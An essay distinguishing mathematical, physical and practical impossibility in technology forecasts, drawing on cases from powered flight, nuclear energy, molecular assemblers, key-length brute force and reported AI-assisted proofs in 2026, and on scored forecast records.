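# Physical impossibility and practical infeasibility in forecasts of technology and AI

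## What people mean when they say a technology is impossible

An impossibility claim is a forecast that no machine will ever do X. Scientists, engineers and journalists have made such claims about aircraft, television and voyages to the Moon, and some people now make them about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system about as capable as a person across most tasks. People often reply by listing experts who said "never" and were wrong. Whether that is a good reply depends on what the forecaster means, because "never" can express at least five different claims, and evidence against one may not count against the others.

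Someone who says "no machine will ever read this encrypted message" may have a mathematical impossibility in mind, where a theorem shows that no procedure can do the task as defined. One example is an old cipher, the one-time pad, which scrambles a message with a random key that is as long as the message and never reused. Every possible message of that length then fits the scrambled text equally well, so no amount of computing can pick out the real one.

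Someone who says a machine can't possibly read a coded message may mean that it is physically impossible, because a law of nature forbids it whatever money, time or skill is available. This would be true if the only copy had left Earth by radio an hour ago, since the machine would have to overtake a signal moving at the speed of light. More often the speaker means that it is practically infeasible. No law forbids reading the message, but doing so needs more energy, time, money or knowledge than anyone can bring to it. The speaker may also mean that codebreakers have tried every method they know and failed, or that no machine will read the message before some unstated date, such as 2040, when nobody will care about its contents.

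| Kind of claim | Example | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical impossibility | No program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop running | A fault in the proof |
| Physical impossibility | No signal can travel faster than light | A new law of physics in place of the present one |
| Practical infeasibility | Television will never pay its way | A cheaper resource |
| Failure of every known method | No ordinary computer can find the two large primes behind a 600-digit product | A new method |
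| Absence by a given date | No AI will prove the Riemann hypothesis before 2035 | An early arrival |

Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, quotes and accepts the computer scientist Toby Walsh's statement of the mathematical case: "no amount of growth in performance will make undecidable problems decidable". An undecidable problem is a yes-or-no question that no program can answer correctly for every input. The standard example is the question in the table about programs that stop. The theorem rules out only a program that answers that question correctly for every input. It allows a program that gives the right answer for most of the software people write and no answer for the rest.

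People often confuse claims about physics with claims about cost. In the Physics Forums thread *What sci-fi movie and book technologies will never be a reality?*, Maximum7 asked which inventions from fiction can never happen. One user replied, "Never say never." Another answered that faster-than-light travel is physically impossible as far as anyone knows. A later user put flying cars and permanent settlements off Earth in a separate category, as scientifically possible but too expensive to happen. Someone then pointed out that flying cars do exist, just not in every driveway. So a claim of practical infeasibility also depends on how widespread a technology must be before people count it as achieved.

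Lee de Forest, an American radio pioneer, was unusually explicit about which claim he was making. In 1926 he granted that television might be feasible in theory and in engineering, but called it an impossibility "commercially and financially" (quoted in McCardle, *Yet Another Ten Failed Technology (or Science) Predictions*, 2011). Cheaper sets and a paying audience were enough to prove him wrong. He also said that a crewed trip to the Moon would never happen "regardless of all future advances" (quoted in McCardle, *Another Ten Failed Technology Predictions*, 2011). This meant that no cheaper rocket or new method could ever make the trip possible. Only a law of nature or a theorem could have supported that claim, and de Forest cited neither.

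Forecasts of when something will be achieved can fail very quickly. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about how the prime numbers are spread along the number line, was open until 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that, one week earlier, forecasters still expected the result in 2035. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that a dinner companion asked him the evening before the news whether such a proof was still several years off, and he replied that nobody should be sure of such things any more. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis*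 reported that the communities around Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, certified the result a day after the announcement. A forecast year is normally the middle of a range, so 2035 did not rule out an earlier proof, but it was still a bad miss. The error was only about timing, since no theorem or law of physics had stood in the way.

### Brute force and the length of a key

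Brute force means solving a problem by trying every candidate answer. A bicycle lock with four digits has 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 combinations. A thief who tries one a second needs at most 2 hours and 47 minutes, and on average about half that. With a fifth digit, he would need ten times as long.

A cipher's key is a secret string of bits, each of which is 0 or 1, so a brute-force search for an n-bit key faces 2^n candidates. For a 20-bit key that is 2^20 = 1,048,576, and a computer that tests a million keys a second can try them all in about one second. Adding a bit doubles the number of candidates, because each of the old keys can continue with a 0 or a 1, so the search takes about two seconds. The same computer needs 18 minutes for 30 bits, nearly 13 days for 40 bits and about 2,300 years for 56 bits.

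Anyone who treated those 2,300 years as a guarantee was relying on practical infeasibility, which cheaper hardware overcame in 1998. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, had a special-purpose machine called Deep Crack, which enthusiasts built for $250,000 and which could break a 56-bit key. Longer keys still favour the defender, because each added bit doubles the number of keys to search. Hardware a thousand times faster lets an attacker search keys only ten bits longer in the same time, and physical law limits how fast any machine can try keys and how little energy each try can use.

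### Lower bounds, upper bounds and conjectures

It is easy to confuse the work one method takes with the work the task requires. An upper bound is a demonstration that some method succeeds with at most a stated amount of a resource. For example, trying every combination opens a four-digit bicycle lock in at most 10,000 tries. A lower bound is a proof that every method needs at least a stated amount.

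The lock also has a lower bound if it only opens or stays shut. A thief who has failed 9,998 times still has two combinations left and no way to tell which is right, so no ordering of the tries can guarantee that he opens it sooner. But if the lock clicks whenever a wheel reaches its right digit, he can set the wheels one at a time, in at most 40 tries. The proof of the lower bound is still valid, but it assumes that a failed try reveals only that the combination is wrong. Every lower bound rests on similar assumptions about what the solver can see and do.

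Key length sets only an upper bound on an attacker's work, because an attacker who knows how the cipher operates can look for a weakness that makes it unnecessary to try every key. Triple DES has a 168-bit key, which was meant to make an attacker face 2^168 candidates. Cryptographers have since found an attack that takes about 2^112 steps, a reduction by a factor of about 72 quadrillion.

In a 1985 paper on hash tables, which store items so that a program can find them again quickly, the computer scientist Andrew Yao proved one limit on their speed and conjectured another. Only the conjecture was later refuted. It held that, in tables of a certain kind, finding the last free slots must take time proportional to x, a measure of fullness. In a table that is 99% full, x is 100 and a program has to look in about 100 places. Most computer scientists believed the conjecture for 40 years. *Undergraduate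 Upends a 40-Year-Old Data Science Conjecture* (Quanta Magazine, 2025) reports that Andrew Krapivin devised a faster table while still an undergraduate, without having heard of the conjecture. The worst-case time in his table grows only as (log x)^2, according to the extract of Quanta's article on SoylentNews. Yao's proof, which still stands, shows that the average search time cannot be below log x in "greedy" tables, which put each new item in the first free slot. Krapivin and two colleagues avoided this limit with a non-greedy table whose average search time does not depend on fullness.

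A hardness conjecture is an unproved assumption that no fast method exists for a class of problems. A lower bound is a proof that no method, including those nobody has thought of yet, can solve a problem in fewer than a certain number of steps. People often speak of hardness conjectures as limits, even though they lack such a proof. The best known is P ≠ NP, the conjecture that computers cannot quickly solve some problems whose answers they can quickly check, such as large Sudokus. Most computer scientists believe it, but Basu and Sabin (2026) reported on 28 November 2026, in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*, that it was still open. Researchers can prove some lower bounds. For example, a 1965 theorem showed that a computer can solve some problems in n^2 steps but not in n, where n is the length of the input. For nearly all the problems that matter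 to cryptographers, researchers have no such proof, so the ciphers rely on conjecture.

Some claims of impossibility depend on an unproven conjecture, such as the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). It concerns formulas built from n true-or-false variables, in clauses of three, and how long it takes to determine whether some setting of the variables makes the whole formula true. Brute force tries all 2^n settings. Faster methods have long existed (one takes about 1.33^n steps), but all of them took time that grows exponentially. The ETH is the conjecture that every method must, meaning that for some fixed c above zero, none can beat 2^(cn). Hundreds of papers had used the hypothesis to derive limits of the form "if the ETH holds, this task is slow". On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI model had disproved the ETH. The conditional theorems remain valid, but if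 the ETH is false, they no longer show that the tasks are slow. NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* reports that Daniel Lokshtanov of the University of California, Santa Barbara, thought about 50 of his own papers might become irrelevant or need another look.

Experts had disagreed about whether the hypothesis was true. Russell Impagliazzo, who proposed it with Ramamohan Paturi, said in a 2012 lecture that it was about as likely to be true as false. Ryan Williams of MIT told AFP, in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*, that he was a prominent sceptic and felt vindicated. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Williams are helping to organise an independent review, and until it ends the disproof remains a claim, though one with machine-checked support.

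Lower bounds for important problems are much rarer. RBC-Ukraine's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків* gives the usual reason, which is that proving a task hard is far more difficult than showing a quick way to do it. A single method is enough to show that a task can be done quickly. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published separate proofs of a lower bound for a quantity called the permanent. For a 2 × 2 table of numbers with rows a, b and c, d, the permanent is ad + bc, while the determinant is ad − bc. Shortcuts exist for computing the determinant at any size. According to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*, Anthropic's proof shows that no scheme of additions and multiplications computes the permanent in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the table. The proof-checking software Lean accepted the proof, but Anthropic warned in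 its notes that no human mathematician had checked it.

Sometimes the two bounds meet, which settles how fast a problem can be solved, at least in the stated model of computing. The schoolbook way to multiply two n × n tables takes about n^3 multiplications. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*, OpenAI published a proof on 24 November that the best possible exponent is exactly 2.25, with a method that attains it and an argument that no method does better. For n = 1,000, that would reduce a billion steps to under six million, ignoring constant factors, which can be large enough to wipe out the gain. Independent experts have not yet confirmed this result either.

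### The never-say-never argument

The never-say-never argument is the inference, common in pamphlets and popular lists, from past failed claims of impossibility to the conclusion that nobody should rule out any technology. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. Experts said that X would never exist.
2. X came to exist, so the experts were wrong about X.
3. The same has happened with many other technologies.
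4. Experts now say that Y will never exist.
5. **The disputed step:** therefore nothing can be ruled out about Y.

The conclusion does not follow from premises 1 to 4 without a further premise, that the claim about Y is of the same kind as the claims about X and rests on equally poor grounds. The lists seldom supply this premise. Purdue University's *The Future of Information Technology* puts Lord Kelvin's claim that heavier-than-air flight is impossible close to Wilbur Wright's guess that it was fifty years off, which is only a claim about a date. It also quotes the patent commissioner Charles Duell as saying that everything that can be invented has been invented, but ANZ Bluenotes (2017) points out that there is no evidence he ever said so. Even a list without these flaws would not be enough, since de Forest's misjudgment of the market for television has no bearing on whether a signal can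 travel faster than light.

Evans, in *Not even wrong*, objects to the same step, and equally criticises people who dismiss a new machine because it looks like a toy. He asks both sides for a theory of why the machine will or will not improve. His example is the Bell Rocket Belt, which flew for 21 seconds and burned almost a litre of fuel per second. A half-hour flight would have taken nearly two tonnes of fuel, which nobody can carry on their back. Engineers could calculate this in 1962. Evans concludes that only a change in the laws of physics could have improved the belt. He is right about the belt, but the calculation doesn't settle whether a person could fly for half an hour with some other engine.

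A milder version is much easier to defend. Thought Leader concludes from its own list of failures that people should be careful when saying "never". A record of confident mistakes supports that caution, but it cannot show that every "never" is worthless.

When people call a technology possible in reply to a claim that physics or mathematics rules it out, they mean that no law or theorem forbids it. They aren't predicting when it will arrive or how likely it is. The cryptographer Nicky Mouha told Basu and Sabin that if somebody proved P = NP, almost all cryptography would become breakable in theory, "though not necessarily broken in practice". The algorithms that OpenAI and Anthropic put forward against the ETH would outperform the older ones only on problems too large for any physical computer to hold, and OpenAI cautioned, in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Models Produce Breakthrough Mathematical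 Proofs and Results*, that practical improvements will take significant further research. A permanent town on Mars would break no known law of physics either, but a forecaster can't infer from that whether anyone will live there by 2100.

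## The case for never ruling a technology out, and what the record supports

The argument for never ruling a technology out rests on a list of past claims of impossibility that proved wrong. Arthur C. Clarke, David Deutsch and Gwern Branwen have each offered a better reason to distrust such claims. Clarke, a science-fiction writer with a degree in physics and mathematics, examined how people come to make these mistakes. Deutsch, a physicist, argues from what a law of nature is, and Branwen, an essayist, from the number of ways to reach most goals.

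### Why a "never" so often fails

In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), Clarke stated what is now called his first law: a distinguished but elderly scientist is almost certainly right when he calls something possible, and very probably wrong when he calls it impossible. He defined "elderly" in physics as over thirty. He attributed mistaken claims of impossibility to two kinds of error.

A failure of nerve occurs when a forecaster has all the relevant facts but refuses to accept what they imply. One of Clarke's examples is Alexander Bickerton, a chemist who had taught the physicist Ernest Rutherford. In 1926 Bickerton calculated that a gram of matter needs about 15,000 calories to escape the Earth's gravity, while a gram of nitroglycerine yields less than 1,500. He concluded that shooting anything to the Moon was basically impossible. Both figures are sound, but they show only that the explosive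 cannot lift its own full weight out of the Earth's gravity. A rocket burns its fuel on the way up and leaves the exhaust behind. The Saturn V weighed about 2,900 tonnes at launch and sent fewer than 50 of them towards the Moon.

In a failure of imagination, the forecaster reasons correctly from everything known but doesn't allow for a decisive fact that is still undiscovered. The philosopher Auguste Comte wrote in 1835 that nobody would ever learn what the stars are made of. No traveller could fetch a sample, and he knew of no other way to find out. By 1860 Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen had shown that each element leaves its own pattern of lines in light, which a telescope can collect from a star. A colleague could have found Bickerton's mistake by checking his assumptions, but nobody could have found Comte's that way because the discovery was still 25 years away.

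In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch argues for the stronger claim that people can bring about any physical change that no law of nature forbids, given the right knowledge. If no technology could ever produce such a change, whatever its makers knew, that permanent failure would itself be a testable regularity in nature. A testable regularity of that sort either is a law of nature or follows from one, so a law would forbid the change after all.

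If Deutsch is right, nothing can stay out of reach for ever merely because it is difficult. It may still stay out of reach for a very long time, since he does not promise that anyone will find the right knowledge. An encrypted file shows how much depends on having that knowledge. Someone with the key can open the file in a moment, so opening it is achievable given the right knowledge, but for someone without the key, finding it is the whole difficulty. Deutsch can answer that finding the key within given limits of time and energy is a separate change, which physics may forbid. That answer preserves his dichotomy, but the forecaster still has to work out how much time and energy the search would take, which is what a claim of practical infeasibility was about in the first place.

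Gwern Branwen argues in *Technology Forecasting* that a technology fails only if every way of building it fails. Critics go wrong when they pick one design, find a step that will probably fail, and conclude that the technology will fail too, because engineers can replace that step. Suppose a design has four steps, each with a 50% chance of working. The chance that all four work is 0.5^4, or about 6%. If each step instead has three independent options, each with a 50% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.5^3 = 87.5% per step, and the chance of completing all four steps is 0.875^4, or about 59%. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and the Apollo programme both pursued several methods in parallel for this reason.

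The arithmetic holds only if the alternatives are independent. If all three need the same missing material, they fail together, and the chance for the whole design falls back to 6%. Branwen accepts that approaches can fail together in this way. He takes a proof from thermodynamics or information theory as a good sign that nobody will reach the goal, because it rules out every approach at once. A bottleneck can have nearly the same effect. He compares two ways of producing a human genome to order. Iterated embryo selection requires turning stem cells into eggs and sperm and back again, and there is probably only one effective procedure for that. Chemists who synthesize a genome from scratch can choose among several methods of joining the pieces. Branwen therefore bets on synthesis, although embryo selection has a considerable head start.

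### Powered flight

Before the Wright brothers, people used flight as a standard example of the impossible. In a 1909 deposition reproduced in Smithsonian Education's *The Wright Brothers*, Wilbur Wright recalled the saying that "a man might as well try to fly". He and his brother Orville were encouraged that thousands of animals with very different bodies can fly. This is an early form of Branwen's argument, since flight in insects, birds and mammals shows that there is more than one way to fly.

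Simon Newcomb, a leading American astronomer, made the most careful case against flying machines. In *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901), he rejected the never-say-never argument, writing that "We have seen many wonders, therefore nothing is impossible" was not a sound inference about a wonder that people had long sought and never found. He gave a good counterexample. For thousands of years geometers had tried to construct a square equal in area to a given circle, using only a ruler and compasses, until a proof showed that no such construction exists. But Newcomb also claimed that inventors don't solve the obvious and long-studied problems. He had no proof that flight was impossible, so the comparison with the circle gave him only a hunch.

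Newcomb also had an engineering argument. If an inventor doubles every dimension of a flying machine, its weight rises eightfold (2^3) but its wing area only fourfold (2^2), so each square metre of wing has to carry twice the load. A toy that can carry a button around a room will stop flying if its maker keeps enlarging it. Newcomb thought that a machine able to carry a man would need a metal so light and rigid that a sheet twenty metres square and a millimetre thick would be as stiff as a board and weigh no more than a ton. Without such a metal, he predicted, a watchmaker would build the first successful flyer, and it would carry nothing heavier than an insect.

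The geometry is correct, but it applies only to machines of the same design. Newcomb says so in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906), after reporting Alexander Graham Bell's objection that a builder could change the model as it grew. Even with the same design, a larger machine could stay up by flying faster. Newcomb explains in the same chapter that a plane surface can bear any weight if it moves fast enough. Lift grows with the square of speed, so a machine twice the size has to fly only about 1.4 times as fast. He worried about how a machine held up only by its speed could stop to land.

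Popular lists quote the end of that chapter, where Newcomb says that nobody could build a practical machine for long flights out of "known substances, known forms of machinery, and known forms of force". He considered this as well demonstrated as any physical fact could be. But his claim was about known methods, and he named discoveries that would overturn it, such as a way to make the Earth repel matter, or a substance a hundred times as strong as steel along with a new force to make use of it. Quartz, in a list of twenty failed predictions, instead describes him as proving that flight was physically impossible.

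Newcomb's claim was false even for the materials of his day. The Wrights used spruce, muslin, steel wire and a petrol engine to build the aircraft they flew on 17 December 1903. Its two stacked wings, braced with struts and wire, provided the stiffness Newcomb had sought in a single sheet of metal. Listing the available materials was easy, but showing that no arrangement of them would fly required a proof that covered every design, and he had considered only a few.

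Engines had also been improving. The engineer Octave Chanute, introducing Wright's *Some Aeronautical Experiments* (1901) in Chicago, said that the lightest steam engine had weighed 60 pounds per horsepower fifteen years earlier, and that much had changed since. The Wrights' 1903 engine weighed about 15 pounds per horsepower. Evans cites the inventor Hiram Maxim, who was trying to fly with steam in the late nineteenth century and believed he had solved every part of the problem except the engine. The internal combustion engine provided more power for its weight.

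Newcomb was right when he used the same wording about another machine, a balloon that some inventors proposed to make by pumping the air out of a thin, hollow shell. His *Side-lights on Astronomy* calls this futile because "no known substance would begin to resist the necessary pressure". More than a century later, airships still fly on gas. A plain sphere of diamond, thin enough to float, would buckle at roughly a fifth of atmospheric pressure. This calculation covers the whole proposal because a thin shell has few features to vary besides its material, but it would not cover a shell with internal bracing.

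The *New York Times* made a different kind of claim, about when a flying machine would work. On 7 October 1903 a machine built by Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, fell into the Potomac River. Two days later the paper's editorial *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly* suggested that mathematicians and mechanics might produce a working machine in one million to ten million years. The writer reached this estimate by analogy, supposing that if evolution took perhaps a thousand years to turn a bird with rudimentary wings into a good flyer, passive matter would need far longer. The Wrights flew 69 days after the editorial appeared. The paper was closer to right about Langley's machine. Pessimists Archive, a project that collects failed predictions, concedes in *When the Wright Brothers Proved the NYtimes Wrong* that the design was a fiasco and barely flew even after Glenn Curtiss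 rebuilt it years later. Not all the press mocked Langley, and one contemporary article, *The Failure of Langley's Aerodrome*, regretted the hostile coverage more than the crash.

Wilbur Wright was pessimistic too, but he never called flight impossible. In May 1900 he wrote to Chanute that he had for some years been "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible to man", as quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Wilbur Wright*. In the summer of 1901 the brothers' new glider produced too little lift, and its best flight covered 389 feet. According to *Not within a Thousand Years*, a history page on the 1901 trials, Wilbur later wrote that he had predicted then that men would fly some day, though "not within our lifetime". Orville remembered the remark as "not within a thousand years", and Time prints a version of that as Wilbur's own prediction. In another account Wilbur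 said fifty years. All three versions concern timing. Wilbur had the best gliding data in the world, but each version was wrong by decades, because he finished the work himself two years later.

According to *They Wouldn't Believe*, Americans disbelieved the first reports of the Wrights' flights partly because important scientists, including Newcomb, had explained in print that such flights were impossible. By 1911, when Harry Atwood flew from St. Louis to New York, Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* was already quoting Newcomb's sentence as a famous mistake.

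### Nuclear energy

On 11 September 1933 Rutherford, by then the world's leading nuclear physicist, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". The report in *The Times* the next morning shows that he was thinking about net energy. Physicists split atoms by firing charged particles at them. He said one hit might release much more energy than the particle had carried, but on average nobody could expect to gain energy this way, because so few particles hit.

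Experiments from the year before support him. John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, working in Rutherford's laboratory, had split lithium atoms with protons. At 250,000 volts, roughly one proton in a billion caused a reaction, which released about 17 million electronvolts (an electronvolt is the energy an electron gains in crossing one volt). Accelerating each proton took 250,000 electronvolts, so they put in about 15 million times as much energy as the reactions released.

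Rutherford's claim, like Newcomb's, was about known methods, but Rutherford was right about them. No refinement of the accelerators of 1933 would have led to a power station. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled from Germany to London, read the newspaper report and disliked its certainty. Within weeks he had thought of a method that avoided Rutherford's objection. Neutrons, which James Chadwick had discovered in 1932, have no electric charge, so atomic nuclei do not repel them. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, the first reaction would set off two more, those would set off four, and the experimenter would no longer have to supply the projectiles. Eighty doublings make about 10^24 reactions, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium.

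Szilard applied for a patent on the nuclear chain reaction in 1934 without knowing which element could sustain one. At the end of 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that neutrons split uranium, and within months several groups, including Szilard's, showed that each split releases two or three more neutrons. On 2 December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago ran the first self-sustaining chain reaction, in a stack of uranium and graphite.

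This is a failure of imagination in Clarke's sense, though it is hard to say what Rutherford should have predicted. A careful listener in 1933 could have objected that he had ruled out only one family of methods. But nobody could then have shown that another method would work, because it required a nucleus with the right properties, and such a nucleus might not have existed. Rutherford may also have been less sure than he sounded. The historian John Jenkin argued in 2011 that Rutherford had privately advised Maurice Hankey, a senior British defence official, to keep an eye on the subject.

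### Famous quotations without a source

Newcomb and Rutherford did say what the lists attribute to them, though the lists may omit some context. Other popular quotations have much weaker sourcing. Quartz quotes the physicist Lord Kelvin as saying in 1895 that "heavier-than-air flying machines are impossible". Many lists repeat the sentence without citing a speech, letter or article, and nobody seems to have found one. Kelvin was certainly a sceptic. In an 1896 letter declining to join the Aeronautical Society, he wrote that he had "not the smallest molecule of faith" in any aerial navigation except ballooning. In 1902 he told an American newspaper that no aeroplane would ever be practically successful. Neither statement cites a law of physics, so the unsourced quotation turns a doubt about engineering into a claim of physical impossibility.

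The evidence is against the story that Charles Duell, the patent commissioner, thought everything had already been invented. In 1902 he said that the inventions of the new century would make all earlier ones look insignificant. Eber Jeffery, who looked into the story in 1940, traced it to an earlier commissioner, Henry Ellsworth, who wrote in 1843 that the pace of invention seemed to announce a time when improvement must end. This was a rhetorical flourish in a report that asked for more room and staff to handle a growing number of patents.

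Thomas Watson, the head of IBM, supposedly said in 1943 that there was a world market for maybe five computers. Quartz concedes that people dispute the wording, and IBM's archivists have found no record of the remark. They suspect a confusion with his son, Thomas Watson Jr., who told shareholders in 1953 that IBM had expected five orders for a new machine, the IBM 701, and had received eighteen. Even if the father had said it, he would have been judging a market, as de Forest did with television.

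### Refusals that turned out to be right

In 1775 the Paris Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine proposed perpetual-motion machines. The usual kind would give out more energy than it takes in. In the same resolution, the Academy refused to examine further attempts to square the circle, trisect an angle or double a cube, the three ancient problems that Newcomb later wrote about.

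The Academy was right on all four counts, and it decided before anyone had the proofs. Pierre Wantzel showed in 1837 that ruler and compasses cannot trisect every angle or double a cube, and Ferdinand von Lindemann showed in 1882 that they cannot square the circle. Physicists established the conservation of energy, which rules out perpetual motion machines, in the 1840s. In 1775 the academicians had little more to go on than a long record of failure and the time they were wasting on inventors. Newcomb also reasoned from a long record of failure, and he was wrong, so a forecaster cannot tell from such a record alone whether something is impossible or just hasn't been done yet.

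Inventors have continued to claim that their machines produce more energy than they consume. In 1986 the US National Bureau of Standards tested a machine that Joseph Newman was trying to patent, and found that in every test it gave out less energy than it took in. Lists of failed predictions leave out cases like this because the sceptics were right.

Lists of experts' mistaken dismissals leave out the dismissals that proved correct, so they are almost useless for estimating how often a "never" fails. If experts dismissed 1,000 proposals and 20 of them later worked, the experts were wrong 2% of the time. If they dismissed only 25 and the same 20 worked, they were wrong 80% of the time. Someone collecting embarrassing quotations would end up with the same list of 20 in both cases.

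A single working machine can refute the claim that a technology will never exist, and can do so at any time, but no amount of waiting can confirm the claim. The number of refuted claims of this kind can therefore only grow, however good the experts are. The same imbalance favors Clarke's first law, because a scientist who says that something is possible, without giving a date, can always say that it hasn't happened yet.

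Isaac Asimov, a biochemist and science-fiction writer, proposed a corollary to the law in 1977: when the public rallies with great fervour around an idea that distinguished but elderly scientists denounce, the scientists are probably right after all. He had fringe beliefs such as astrology in mind. His corollary is as much a rule of thumb as the law, but it usefully draws attention to where the pressure to believe an idea comes from. Many people would like free energy to be possible, while few had an emotional stake in whether uranium gives off neutrons.

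The astronomer Carl Sagan answered the appeal to mocked geniuses in a line that Evans quotes. He granted that people laughed at Columbus and the Wright brothers, then added, "But they also laughed at Bozo the Clown." Sagan's point is that even if every great inventor was ridiculed, most people who are ridiculed could still be wrong.

Lists of failed forecasts give a better picture when they include optimistic ones. Quartz lists the sceptics alongside three optimistic forecasts: Wernher von Braun's plan for a crewed mission to Mars by 1982, a 1954 promise that nuclear electricity would be "too cheap to meter", and flying cars, which people have expected within ten years for about eighty years. Each forecast was of something physically possible.

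### Molecular machines

The long dispute over molecular assemblers shows what can happen to a technology after its supporters have argued, with some success, that no physical law forbids it. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler described assemblers as molecular-scale machines that would build almost any stable structure by guiding reactive molecules into place. His main argument was that something similar already exists in every living cell, where ribosomes join small molecules into proteins according to genetic instructions.

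Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules, replied in *Scientific American* in 2001 that such machines were impossible. A chemical reaction involves many atoms at once, and he argued that the "fingers" needed to control them all would be too fat to fit into the space. He also argued that the atoms would stick to the fingers instead of letting go. He presented both as fundamental problems that no engineer could avoid.

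In an exchange that *Chemical & Engineering News* published in 2003, Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers, and that ribosomes and enzymes do precise chemistry without them. Smalley accepted the example but objected that enzymes work in water and that the chemistry of living cells cannot make steel or silicon chips. He asked what an assembler that worked without water would use in place of an enzyme. Drexler replied that a machine could hold a reactive molecule and press it against the right spot, as he had worked out in detail in *Nanosystems* (1992). Smalley did not believe that simple mechanical motion could control a reaction well enough.

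Smalley had called the machines physically impossible, but his argument about fingers counted against only one method, and Drexler had some justification for saying he had not proposed it. Drexler did not have a working design, however. A committee of the US National Research Council reviewed the question in 2006 and found that nobody could reliably predict how fast or accurate such systems might eventually be, or what range of reactions they might carry out. Forty years after *Engines of Creation*, nobody has built a general-purpose assembler. Researchers can move single atoms with the tip of a microscope and fold DNA into chosen shapes, but these techniques are still far from a molecular factory.

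Drexler's claim that assemblers are possible may still be true, but it was little help in predicting the following forty years. An investor in 1986 who fully accepted Drexler's physics would still have needed evidence about working parts and rates of progress to judge whether to expect a product in his own lifetime.

### What scored forecasts can add

Scoring every forecast in a complete set avoids the bias of selective lists. In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they thought very likely to appear by the end of the century. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), Richard Albright asked a panel to judge all 100. The panel found that fewer than half had arrived on time. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications were correct, compared with fewer than half in every other field. Albright attributed the difference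 to the long, steady fall in the cost of computing, which gave forecasters a trend to follow.

In 2022, for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, the consultancy Arb Research collected predictions by the science-fiction writers Clarke, Asimov and Robert Heinlein and judged whether each had come true. The shares below exclude predictions it found too ambiguous to judge.

| Forecaster | Right | Wrong | Share right |
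|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 47% |
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 44% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 32% |

Clarke, who formulated the first law, was therefore wrong slightly more often than he was right. That is a respectable record for specific predictions, many of them decades ahead, and it does not mean he did worse than guessing, since a specific prediction does not start with even odds. But it is well short of the law's "almost certainly right", and it shows how much Clarke's confidence about what is possible depends on leaving out the date.

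These two studies deal mainly with things that people expected to happen, and Kahn and Wiener's list contains nothing else. The studies therefore measure how often optimists are wrong and give no error rate for claims that something will never happen. Some lists of such claims could be scored. In a 1950 essay, Heinlein listed things that people would not get "soon, if ever", including time travel, faster-than-light travel, the transmission of matter by radio and a permanent end to war. None of those four has happened, but a handful of entries from one author is too few to yield an error rate. A scorer would also have to separate "not soon" from "never", which Heinlein's wording combines.

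*Five technological achievements! (That we won't see any time soon.)* (Muir, 2025) is a more recent list and would be easier to score. Muir names developments that he does not expect by 2050, including a crewed return trip to Mars, asteroid mining and commercial fusion power. He will count his fusion forecast as wrong if a commercial reactor sells electricity at no more than three times the price of the most expensive conventional source. He lists perpetual motion and faster-than-light travel separately, under "no useful new physics", and admits that a discovery there could surprise him. He also doubts that anyone will make meaningful use of asteroids this century, and he does not think that large airships, which Newcomb had considered a better prospect than the aeroplane, will ever return.

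## The case from physical law: keys that no computer could guess

Cryptographers say that nobody will ever find a random 256-bit key by brute force, because just counting through the candidates would take more energy than anyone could collect. Their argument does not depend on a record of failed attempts, and if it is correct, it applies even to machines that nobody has designed yet. Newcomb wanted to show an equally general impossibility for aircraft but could not.

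### Schneier's counter

The cryptographer Bruce Schneier gives the best-known version of the argument in *The Doghouse* (2009), quoting from his 1996 textbook *Applied Cryptography*. He was mocking Crypteto, a product whose sellers boasted of a 49,152-bit key. He saw no reason to use a key longer than 256 bits, since no attacker could finish a brute-force search even at that length.

Schneier imagines a computer that does nothing but count, because an attacker who tries every key must at least run through them all. Each time the computer changes a bit, it uses at least kT of energy, where T is its temperature in kelvins (degrees above absolute zero) and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. He runs the computer at 3.2 kelvins, his figure for the background temperature of space (the measured value is 2.7). Cooling it further would take energy to run a refrigerator.

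The Sun gives off about 1.2 × 10^34 joules a year. Schneier calculated that this could power 2.7 × 10^56 bit changes, enough to run a 187-bit counter through all its values. An attacker who enclosed the Sun and captured all its energy for 32 years would gain only five more bits, because 32 is 2^5. A typical supernova could power a 219-bit counter. These estimates cover only the counting and leave no energy for testing the keys. Schneier concluded that no brute-force search for a 256-bit key could succeed unless "computers are built from something other than matter and occupy something other than space".

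Schneier's readers soon began checking his figures. One of them, Jack Mott, calculated that a 256-bit search would take the energy of 509,485,193 supernovas, and May (1996) replied to him in *Re: key bit lengths*. Mott's number fits Schneier's formula only if the attacker also captures the neutrinos, which carry about a hundred times the energy Schneier counted. Without them, the search takes about 51 billion supernovas.

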